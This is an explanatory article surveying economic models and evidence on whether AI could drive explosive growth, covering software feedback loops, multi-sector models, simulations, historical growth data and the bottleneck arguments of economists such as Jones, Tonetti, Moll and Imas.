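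Forecasters who expect a fast software loop now think it might start later than they first predicted. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming people in every intellectual field in about 13 months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

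The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of the change after coding agents improved faster than the group had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for the project's milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. These revisions concern when the loop would start, and a later start would not make it weaker.

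Defenders of the software argument can also reply that the loop matters even without full automation. Chan and colleagues argue that as AI takes over more tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research that produces the next one. In the simple model from the previous section, if r is 1.2 and AI does half the research, the loop gain (f × r) is 0.6. An outside improvement of 1% then leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If AI does three-quarters of the research, the total is 10%. Above about 83%, the loop gain exceeds 1 and the total grows without limit.

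This reply shows that partial automation can have large effects, but also that the last tasks to be automated are especially important. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. Treating that as the automation share gives a loop gain of 0.31 and an eventual total of about 1.5%. Even these figures may be too high if AI has taken over the easier tasks first and the rest are essential. Chan and colleagues accept that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

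## The view that chips and reinvested output drive the acceleration

At today's level of automation, the software loop is too weak to accelerate on its own. Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model adds the feedback loops through chips and reinvested output, along with research that makes the rest of the economy more productive. With their preferred numbers, growth starts to accelerate once AI does about an eighth of the work in every sector.

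### Four ways back to more AI labour

The model has three research sectors. The first improves AI software (S), the second improves hardware quality (H), and the third does all other research, which raises general productivity (A), the output that the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A fourth sector produces ordinary goods and services (Y), and the economy invests part of this output in compute. AI does a fixed share f of the tasks in each sector. Growth accelerates if

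f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / (1 − α) > 1

Each r is the returns to research in that sector, and 1 − α is the labour share, the fraction of the economy's income that goes to workers. The left side is the loop gain of the whole economy. Each term is one way a 1% increase in AI labour leads to a further increase.

The software term is f × r, the same loop gain as for the software loop alone, and the chip research term has the same form.

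Ordinary production contributes the money for chips. When AI does a share f_Y of the tasks, 1% more AI labour eventually raises output by f_Y%. If the economy always spends the same share of its output on compute, it then buys f_Y% more chips.

General research also contributes through money. It raises productivity by f_A × r_A%, but output rises by more because a more productive economy can afford more machines and buildings. With a labour share of 0.6, a 1% gain in productivity first raises output by 1%. Investing a constant share of output then adds 1% to the stock of machines and buildings, which raises output by another 0.4%. That extra output pays for more machines and buildings, and so on. The total gain is 1%/0.6, or about 1.67%, which is why the formula divides by the labour share.

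### From 10% automation to acceleration

Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5 and r_A at 0.32. The table works through two cases.

| Sector | Contribution if AI did everything | 10% automation everywhere | Software research fully automated, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
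| General research | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Loop gain | | 0.75 | 1.33 |

In the first case the feedback is strong but fades. An outside increase of 1% in AI labour eventually becomes 4%, and then growth returns to its old rate. In the second case growth keeps accelerating. For this to happen, AI has to do about 13% of tasks if automation is equal in all sectors, 20% of chip research tasks if it works only in chip research, or about 100% of software research tasks if it works only in software research.

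The software case shows why other sectors matter so much to this view. With r_S at 1, a fully automated software lab is exactly at the threshold for acceleration, and a little automation elsewhere is enough to pass it. With 5% automation elsewhere, the loop would still accelerate if r_S were only 0.7, so someone who finds the evidence for the software loop unconvincing could still expect acceleration.

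Chip research, however, supplies two-thirds of the loop gain in the first case because its r of 5 is much higher than the others. Trammell and Korinek also estimate an r of 5 by comparing growth in chip efficiency with growth in the research workforce behind it, which was a fifth as fast. They warn that this assumes chip researchers got no help from advances in other industries. If half of the progress came from those advances, r_H would be about 2.5. The threshold would then rise from 13% to 20% for equal automation and from 20% to 40% for chip research alone.

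Even 20% sounds low because the formula, like the simple f × r rule, treats no task as essential. Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks and find that growth can still accelerate if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

The formula doesn't give dates, so Davidson and colleagues ran simulations calibrated to recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere, the equations reach a finite-time singularity in about six years. With 15% automation in every sector, reaching it takes 16 years, and with 20% it takes 9. The 20% case has a higher loop gain than the software case (1.51 against 1.33) but takes three years longer, probably because it relies mainly on new chips, which take longer to arrive than better software.

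Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated investment rates are unrealistic and that their value for software returns comes from other fields. The investment rates mainly affect the dates. If the economy invested half as much of its output, each round of the loop would add less compute, but a 1% rise in output would still pay for 1% more chips, so the threshold would not change. The value for software returns, however, affects the threshold itself. If r_S were 0.5, full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere would give a loop gain of 0.83, and growth would eventually slow down instead of reaching a singularity within six years, as it does in the simulation.

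### Workers that companies can build

The multi-sector model is part of a broader argument that begins with how machines raise output today. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) uses the example of giving a billion excellent laptops to the people whose work would benefit most, which would raise world output. A second billion would help somewhat less, and after ten billion, another billion would make little difference because nobody would be left to use them. If companies could also build AI systems that used the laptops as well as people do, there would no longer be a shortage of users.

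Economists call an input accumulable if an economy can get more of it by investing its output. Machines are accumulable, but human labour in rich countries no longer is. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can do every kind of work, output is proportional to the number of machines, and so is the number of new machines the economy can build. The economy then grows exponentially even if technology never improves, at a rate that depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If technology does improve, growth is faster than exponential. For example, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

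This is why ordinary production has a weight of exactly 1 in the formula. If AI did all of it, the loop gain would already be 1, which means steady exponential growth. Research of any kind would then raise the gain above 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach a similar conclusion from increasing returns to scale. A second factory just like the first should double output. A larger economy can also do more research, and a discovery made in one factory is useful in all the others. Doubling the physical inputs therefore eventually more than doubles output. In most growth models this does not cause runaway growth, because the economy cannot double its workers by investing. AI that could replace workers would remove that obstacle.

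Growth can still accelerate if a second factory adds less than the first, perhaps because good sites are scarce. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if the elasticity of output to physical inputs, plus the returns to general research, exceeds 1. They use 0.32 for the returns to research, as Davidson and colleagues do, so growth accelerates as long as 1% more machines and AI workers raise output by more than 0.68%.

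Erdil and Besiroglu also ask how fast such an economy would grow if research contributed nothing. The answer depends on the cost of building an AI worker as productive as the average American worker. They assume software as efficient as the human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10^15 operations per second. At 2023 hardware prices, enough computing power for one such worker cost about $15,000. That is a small fraction of what an American worker produces in a year, so each AI worker would soon earn enough to pay for another. Output would grow by 30% a year or more if the economy saved at least 20% of its income, a normal rate for a Western country.

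The required saving rate is sensitive to the price of an AI worker. It is about 32% at $30,000 per worker, and at $150,000 the economy would have to save everything it produced. The estimate covers computing and electricity but not a robot body, so it suits office work much better than physical work such as plumbing. On the other hand, it ignores any further fall in chip prices. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that delays of a few years between investing and getting a working AI system reduce growth only slightly.

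A third argument in the same paper does not depend on feedback. If AI quickly took over a large part of the economy's work, output would jump. An economy whose output quadrupled in five years would grow by 32% a year over that period, even if growth then returned to its old rate. This would count as explosive growth by the usual definition but would not be self-sustaining acceleration.

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and a preference for goods made by people, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They caution against high confidence in this estimate because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

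Land is the simplest example of an input that nobody can build more of. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5% of the economy's income, and that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If the resource share stays at 5%, fully automated production with steadily improving technology settles into exponential growth instead of accelerating. That growth would still be very fast, since each 1% of technological progress would raise output by about 20%, compared with about 1.5% today. If research is automated too, growth accelerates despite the scarcity of land. This holds only while other inputs can partly replace land and energy. If they eventually cannot, the resource share rises and growth comes to depend on using resources more efficiently, though a long period of acceleration could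 come first.

### Ordinary work or research

Public discussion of recursive growth usually focuses on AI researchers, but some economists think that automating ordinary work matters more. In the multi-sector formula, automating all general research and nothing else gives a loop gain of 0.53, compared with 1 for automating all ordinary production instead.

In their review, Trammell and Korinek explain why automating production would speed up growth more than automating research alone. If machines do all the research but people are still essential in factories, shops and hospitals, the supply of workers limits output and therefore investment in research, while new ideas get harder to find. With returns to research of about a third, the feedback between output and research fades, and technology's long-run growth rate rises only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If machines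 do all the production, factories can build more factories, and growth is much faster even if research continues at its present pace.

The comparison relies partly on past research to predict how productive AI researchers will be, and they might be more productive than it suggests. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that average researcher ability has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. Without this decline, returns to research (r_A) would have been about 0.6 instead of a third. A lab can avoid the decline by copying its best AI researcher instead of hiring a weaker one. With r_A at 0.6, automating general research alone would bring the formula's total to 1, the same as automating ordinary production.

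Chip research is harder to reconcile with the view that ordinary work matters more. With r_H at 5, automating one percentage point of chip research strengthens the loop five times as much as automating one percentage point of all other production. If that value is right, the important distinction is between chip research and everything else. But the 5 is less certain than the 1 for ordinary production, because it comes from the history of one industry that may have had outside help, whereas the 1 follows from the assumption that the economy invests a constant share of its output.

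Research may also be unable to get far ahead of the economy. Some discoveries depend on experience with using a technology, and an economy gains more of this experience as it produces and sells more. A million AI researchers might then have to wait for factories and customers to supply the information they need. Short-lived profits could be another obstacle. A company that invents a better process earns extra money from it only until somebody invents a better one. If automated research made every invention obsolete within weeks, few companies would pay for that research. In economic models where this effect is strong, automating research need not raise growth at all, and in one of them partial automation lowers it. Neither obstacle would stop machines from building more machines with existing technology.

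Even so, automating research first could be the quickest way to automate everything else. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now, and the capacity has been doubling every ten months. The resulting burst of discoveries might fade if research remained the only automated activity. But it might also produce robots and software that take over ordinary work, and then the acceleration would continue.

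Full automation might also arrive without any such burst. As long as some machine could do a person's job at some price, rising wages would eventually make that machine worth buying. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect automated production to bring rapid growth at some point, whether or not today's AI leads to it soon.

The two routes should look different in economic statistics. If machines were beginning to replace labour throughout the economy, owners of capital would receive a rising share of income, and computers and robots would make up a fast-growing share of investment. Trammell and Korinek found almost no such signs in data up to 2025. This is evidence that an acceleration driven by ordinary production had not yet begun, but it is much weaker evidence against one that begins in AI labs, because the labs could change a great deal before national accounts showed it.

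### A simulated economy

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, simulates the loop through money and chips in more detail. Investment pays for chips, chip factories and research, which determine effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by software efficiency. The effective compute used in training determines which tasks AI can do, and the rest is used to run AI and determines how many "digital workers" can do those tasks. These workers raise output, and the economy invests part of the increase in AI.

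In the model, a planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop. Building up chips and other equipment very quickly costs extra, and both energy and hardware efficiency are limited. The model leaves out all productivity growth from sources other than AI, which tends to make its growth figures too low.

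GATE also allows for bottlenecks. Its default setting implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, so work that AI can't do holds back the rest of the economy. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in GATE is still very fast long before full automation. In the model, world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and growth above 30% requires automating about 50% to 70%.

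Potlogea and Ho call these default results "far too aggressive to be plausible". In the simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They tried three changes that should slow growth. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less. In the second, investors don't know whether AI will ever be able to do more than 30% of tasks. In the third, people who lose their jobs to AI never find work in other tasks. With all three changes, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, similar to East Asia's fastest years of growth in the twentieth century. Growth still exceeds 30% a year around full automation.

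The main reason to doubt these figures is the size of the investment behind them. In the default simulation, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho note that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner would spend an enormous amount to automate much of that work a little sooner. Adding the weaker research incentives and the uncertainty about automation reduces the investment only to about 15% of world output. Actual investment was a small fraction of that, and Potlogea and Ho say they don't know the main reason for the gap.

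"GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation" treats the gap between modeled and actual AI investment as modest evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap could equally be evidence that investors know of obstacles missing from the model, such as the difficulty of robotics or the slow spread of new technology among businesses. In either case, the model's growth figures describe an economy that has spent far more on AI than ours. If AI could do 30% of tasks tomorrow, there would not be nearly enough chips to run all the digital workers that GATE assumes.

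GATE and the software argument also predict different kinds of acceleration. Potlogea and Ho say that a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense, with AI improving enormously while the economy grows at an ordinary rate, can't happen in the model. In GATE, software efficiency can rise several hundredfold in a year only if the whole economy grows by something like 1,000%. This follows from how GATE links software to the economy, so the model's results are not evidence against a faster software loop inside a lab.

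### The record of the last twelve thousand years

There are no modern data against which to check simulations of a fully automated economy. The closest precedent is the historical feedback loop between population and technology, which Kremer (1993) modeled in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In Kremer's model, technology determines how many people the land can feed, and a larger population improves technology faster. The model implies that a population twice as large should grow at twice the percentage rate, and Kremer found that world population had followed this pattern over most of history.

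Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. If population drives technology, the societies that started with more people should have advanced further. According to Davidson's 2021 report, the ranking of five regions by technology in 1500 CE exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120. However, five regions is a very small sample, and those with more people may have had other advantages, such as better land.

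Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied the growth of world output from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. The early figure assumes 4 million people living on $400 a year each. Roodman fitted an equation in which the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, and added random shocks to represent events like the Black Death. The equation fits the data well overall. In its projection from 2019, output becomes infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years.

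That date is not reliable as a forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Roodman's own tests show where the equation fits poorly. When fitted only to data up to 1700, it gives about a 5% chance that the economy would be as large in 1820 as it actually was. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also surprisingly high given the earlier data, and those since 1990 are surprisingly low. The nineteenth century therefore looks more like a break with the past than a smooth continuation of it.

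Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, raises the more basic objection that the early data are too poor to show any pattern. Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman quotes the compilers of another widely used set of estimates, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Some early figures may also be circular, because historians partly inferred them from their own ideas about how populations grow. Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single jump explains the evidence at least as well as thousands of years of gradual acceleration.

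If a feedback loop drove the acceleration, restoring the loop with AI workers should make growth accelerate again, but a single jump would give no reason to expect this. Davidson's report describes one theory of such a jump, in which the economy escaped its dependence on land once technology made factories more profitable than farms. That change has no obvious counterpart in AI.

Garfinkel's critics reply that bad data can't establish the single jump either. One commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that a theory with several separate periods of steady growth has more adjustable parts than one with continuous acceleration, so it should have to fit the data much better. The commenter also points out that growth after 1500, where the data are best, sped up over several centuries. A second commenter questions the test itself, because Kremer's pattern requires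 the growth rate to double whenever the economy doubles, but growth accelerates even if the rate rises by less. This commenter estimates that since 10,000 BCE, each doubling of the economy has raised its growth rate by about 46%.

The early data are probably too weak to settle whether growth accelerated before about 1500, but the data are better for the other half of the feedback explanation. In richer countries, the link from more output to more people broke around 1880. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as it should have if that link had caused the acceleration. This fits the feedback theory well, although a single jump in growth that ended around 1900 would look the same.

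Davidson argued that feedback played an important role in the historical acceleration. In 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 25%, but called that estimate unstable. The estimate combined the chance that human-level AI would arrive in time with a chance of at least one in three that such AI would then cause explosive growth.

The historical loop also differed from the one in the multi-sector model because population growth increased the labour available for every task at once. An additional person could farm, build, trade, raise children or invent a better plough. The historical record therefore gives some support to the claim that growth would accelerate if AI could do nearly everything people do. It gives much less support to a threshold of 13%, since no past economy had a rapidly growing supply of workers who could do only an eighth of the jobs.

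## The view that unautomated work keeps growth moderate

Many growth economists expect much slower growth than these simulations produce, even if AI becomes extremely capable. They argue that producing almost anything takes many kinds of work, and that the kinds machines can't do will limit total output. Charles Jones, whose equation underlies most models of the software loop, calls these limiting tasks "weak links". Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

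*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on the essay, notes that the American economy kept growing by about 2% a year while computing power became 100 million times cheaper in the fifty years after 1970. It would have been natural for someone in 1970 who knew about this coming fall in price to expect most workers to become obsolete.

### The ceiling on output

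Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, each done by a tenth of the workforce, and AI then does nine of them in unlimited quantities. If extra work on one task can never make up for a shortage of another, output depends entirely on the tenth task. All the workers can now move to that task, so ten times as many people do it as before. Output rises tenfold, and more AI work on the other nine tasks can't raise it further.

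Plentiful work on some tasks usually makes up partly for scarce work on others. For example, a builder with unlimited computer simulations might need fewer site inspections. The elasticity of substitution (theta, or θ) measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. The tenfold limit applies when θ is close to 0. If θ is 0.5, abundant work on the other nine tasks raises the limit by another factor of ten, to the same hundredfold limit as in Tadepalli's model of research.

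The usual equation for combining the two kinds of labour, when all tasks matter equally, is

N^((θ−1)/θ) = f^(1/θ) × M^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f)^(1/θ) × L^((θ−1)/θ)

N is effective labour, M is AI labour, L is human labour, and f is the share of tasks that AI does. When θ is below 1, the exponent (θ−1)/θ is negative, so the AI term shrinks towards zero as M grows. With unlimited AI labour, only the human term remains, and effective labour reaches at most (1−f)^(1/(θ−1)) times what people could supply alone. The table gives this ceiling for several values.

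| Share of tasks AI can do | θ near 0 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 100 million |

Getting near the ceiling can take a great deal of AI. With θ at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, ten times as much AI labour as human labour makes effective labour 11 times as large. A hundred times as much AI labour makes it 55 times as large, and a thousand times as much makes it 93 times as large.

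These ceilings are finite, but many are very high. If effective labour rose a hundredfold in 20 years, it would grow by 26% a year on average. So a ceiling alone isn't enough to keep growth moderate. People would also have to remain essential for a large share of tasks for a long time.

### Spending moves to what stays expensive

The economist William Baumol pointed out in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often become a smaller part of the economy. Farming is the standard example. Machines made food so cheap that people now spend most of their income on other things, many of which still take a lot of human work.

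The same elasticity describes this shift. Suppose θ is 0.5 and people spend half their income on automated goods and half on goods that need human labour. If the relative price of automated goods falls by a factor of 100, the relative quantity people buy rises only by a factor of ten. Spending on automated goods falls from half of the total to about 9%, so a further fall in their price matters much less.

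Automation pushes the other way, because each newly automated task adds to the share of spending that goes to machines. Aghion and colleagues model how these two forces offset each other. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People end up with a vanishing share of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, and the economy grows at a steady rate. This resembles the United States for most of the twentieth century, when the growth rate and the division of income between capital and labour stayed fairly stable under continual automation.

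Computers are a more recent case. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income earned by information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Over roughly half a century, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of 50 million. If θ is below 1, the income share should fall when a machine gets cheaper but doesn't take over enough new tasks. AI that kept learning new kinds of work could push the share up again.

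### Measuring past automation

To find out how much bottlenecks mattered in the past, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool compile a record of which tasks machines had taken over and when, because none existed. It listed a hundred or more essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far businesses had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

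A business gains little when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it typically switches when the two cost about the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving at a task where the worker would have improved little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs.

They then calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. On this account, automated work would have kept getting cheaper, but the remaining work would have held the economy back.

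The calculation relies heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the measured advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The result is less sensitive to the elasticity, θ. With θ at 0.1 instead of their preferred 0.3, automation still accounts for at least 57% of productivity growth.

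Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for θ on studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for workers. The estimates they cite range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and they treat these as upper limits because businesses can also respond to prices by changing which tasks machines do. But the studies cover ordinary changes in wages and prices, so they are weak evidence about an economy with a thousand times as much of one kind of labour as of another.

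Jones and Tonetti also ask how much output would rise if AI made some of today's work infinitely productive. Software is about 2% of American output, and unlimited software would raise output by 2% if θ is 0.5 and by 0.9% if θ is 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which they count as a third of output, the gain would be 50% if θ is 0.5 and a little under 20% if θ is 0.3.

These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that all other workers and machines stay where they are. If AI replaced half the workforce and those workers moved into the remaining human jobs, the 20% gain would become nearly 50%, and more once companies had built extra machines for them to use. The software figure also covers only what software does today, while most forecasts of rapid growth assume that better software will take over work that other people do now.

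### Two simulated futures

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Their returns to research are a third, almost the same as for general research in the multi-sector model. They simulate two speeds of improvement, one based on American business as a whole and the other on the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast.

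| | AI continues the past pattern | All machines improve as they have in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback (above 1, growth explodes) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Outcome if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Growth eventually settles at 19% a year | Infinite output before 2060 |

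In the slower scenario, average income in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at its present rate. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether AI eventually does every task or leaves 3% of them to people forever. Data from the next few decades might therefore be of little help in predicting how such a process ends.

Even in this scenario, growth is not moderate in the very long run. The feedback is so close to the threshold that slightly faster automation would make growth explode, though after a long delay. In the faster scenario, the feedback is twice as strong as an explosion requires, but the explosion still takes decades because the economy has to automate its last weak links first.

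Critics think both scenarios automate work too slowly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites an earlier draft of the paper, in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. It attributes the gap between such figures and AI companies' expectations largely to economists' emphasis on weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that by July the paper's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% in 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then on the view that automation will come sooner.

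The critics' objection to the faster scenario has some merit. In that scenario, machines initially take over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, replacing half of them would take around 17 years. The rate rises during the simulation, but its starting value is based on the computer industry's record. If AI systems and robots learned to do half of today's human work within five years, neither scenario would describe the result.

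### What double-digit growth would require

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding but doubt that economic growth will soon do the same. They are responding to predictions such as that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They see 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous.

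That baseline is moderate only by comparison. An economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in the same time and a hundred times as large in 30 years. Moll and Imas recommend deciding how rich people will be at some future date and then working out the growth rate, because modest-sounding rates can imply extraordinary incomes.

They are also well above some earlier estimates. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, in which AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that raises the estimate to 0.7 points.

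Moll and Imas agree that standard theory allows double-digit growth. A textbook model can produce a short explosion if capital replaces labour fast enough. They argue that five assumptions must all hold for this to happen in practice:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the additional output, and companies invest to produce it.
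4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively.

Baumol's argument underlies the second assumption. Spending could shift to messy jobs that are hard to automate, to scarce physical inputs, or to what Moll and Imas call relational goods, where human contact is part of what the customer wants. The fourth assumption relates to Jones's warning that weak links may bring forward the dangers of AI while delaying its benefits. An AI that was superhuman only at software could do great damage by helping someone hack the financial system, long before it could do most people's jobs.

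A list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 17%. But AI that could automate the whole economy could probably automate research too, so the real chance would be higher. The fifth assumption may not be necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, cheap AI workers could make the economy grow by 30% a year even if research contributed nothing. Moll and Imas have a stronger case on the first two assumptions, since slow automation or a shift in spending would also weaken Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation.

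Moll, though not Imas, has bet on the outcome, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll and Andrew Ho win if inflation-adjusted US output per person does not rise by 15% or more within a year before the end of 2033. The measure compares each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. Moll has staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Ho has staked $200,000 against $50,000 from two others.

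At these odds, each side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. The bet is a poor test of the 4% to 5% baseline because Moll would win even if growth reached 12% in 2032, which Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely, or 30% in 2036.

### How fast automation has to spread

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not stop an acceleration if AI removes them quickly enough. Korinek, a co-author, now works with Anthropic, as does Jones, so the disagreement is not simply between AI companies and academic economists.

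Suppose again that θ is 0.5, that AI does 90% of tasks, and that there is 100 times as much AI labour as human labour. Effective labour is then 55 times what people could supply alone. If AI labour doubles and people still do the same 10% of tasks, effective labour rises only to 71. If the share of tasks people do also falls to about 7%, effective labour rises to 107, almost as much as it would without a bottleneck.

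The general condition is that the unautomated share of tasks must shrink at least (1−θ) times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour. This follows from the equation for effective labour, where the human term stays in proportion to the AI term only if (1−f) × (M/L)^(1−θ) doesn't rise. In Baumol's terms, the condition means that automation moves spending towards machines at least as fast as falling prices move it away. The feedback loop must also be strong enough to accelerate under full automation, as the earlier sections explained.

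Meeting this condition would require much faster automation than in the past. If AI labour doubled every year relative to human labour, the share of tasks left to people would have to shrink by about 29% a year with θ at 0.5, or 38% with θ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at 1.7% a year.

If automation is slower than this, effective labour per person eventually grows at roughly the rate at which the share of tasks done by humans shrinks, divided by (1−θ). With θ at 0.3, the historical rate of automation gives growth of about 2.4% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require AI to take over half of the remaining human tasks about every four years, or about every five years if θ is 0.5.

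The same reasoning applies inside an AI laboratory, where the scarce input might be computing power for experiments rather than human work. For the wider economy, it implies that how fast AI learns new tasks matters at least as much as the number of AI workers.

### Whether AI will do the last tasks

Growth can keep accelerating indefinitely only if AI eventually does every task or comes ever closer to doing so. This is because the share of tasks left to people must keep shrinking by a fixed percentage, which eventually takes it below any level above zero. If people must always do 3% of tasks, the share eventually stops shrinking, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti guess that this rate would be about 0.5% a year.

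They take no position on whether such tasks exist, and simulate the economy both with and without them. But they expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, including comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Jones nevertheless considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. Moll and Imas leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

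Economists who expect faster growth emphasise that bottlenecks raise wages in the jobs that remain, which creates an incentive to automate those jobs too. This is why Trammell and Korinek expect full automation at some point. The argument is persuasive for jobs such as wiring a house, but not for professional sport, where replacing the players with robots would change the product, even if the robots played better.

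It is less clear that jobs of that kind are essential in the sense the equation requires. If θ is below 1, people would spend nearly all their income on human services once everything else was almost free, even if they spend little on those services today. But they might instead decide they had watched enough live sport and use more of the things machines make. Growth could then continue even though people still did some jobs, because those jobs would no longer limit the rest of the economy.

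Explosive growth could last a long time even if some tasks always required people. If people always had to do 3% of tasks, the ceiling on effective labour would be about 150 times the human level with θ at 0.3, and about 1,100 times with θ at 0.5. Growing at 30% a year, effective labour would take 19 years to reach the lower ceiling and nearly 27 to reach the higher one.

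## How quickly research meets diminishing returns

The returns to research (r) matter most to the view that better software is enough to accelerate growth, because software progress can accelerate by itself only if r is above 1. If better chips and reinvested output also contribute, acceleration is possible with a lower r. Economists who emphasise weak links could accept a much higher r and still not expect explosive growth. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, partly because they cover different fields and use different measures of research effort.

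### Dividing one growth rate by another

In Jones's equation, extra research effort raises the growth rate of efficiency, and past gains in efficiency lower it. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate for years, these two effects must have cancelled out. That happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

r = λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

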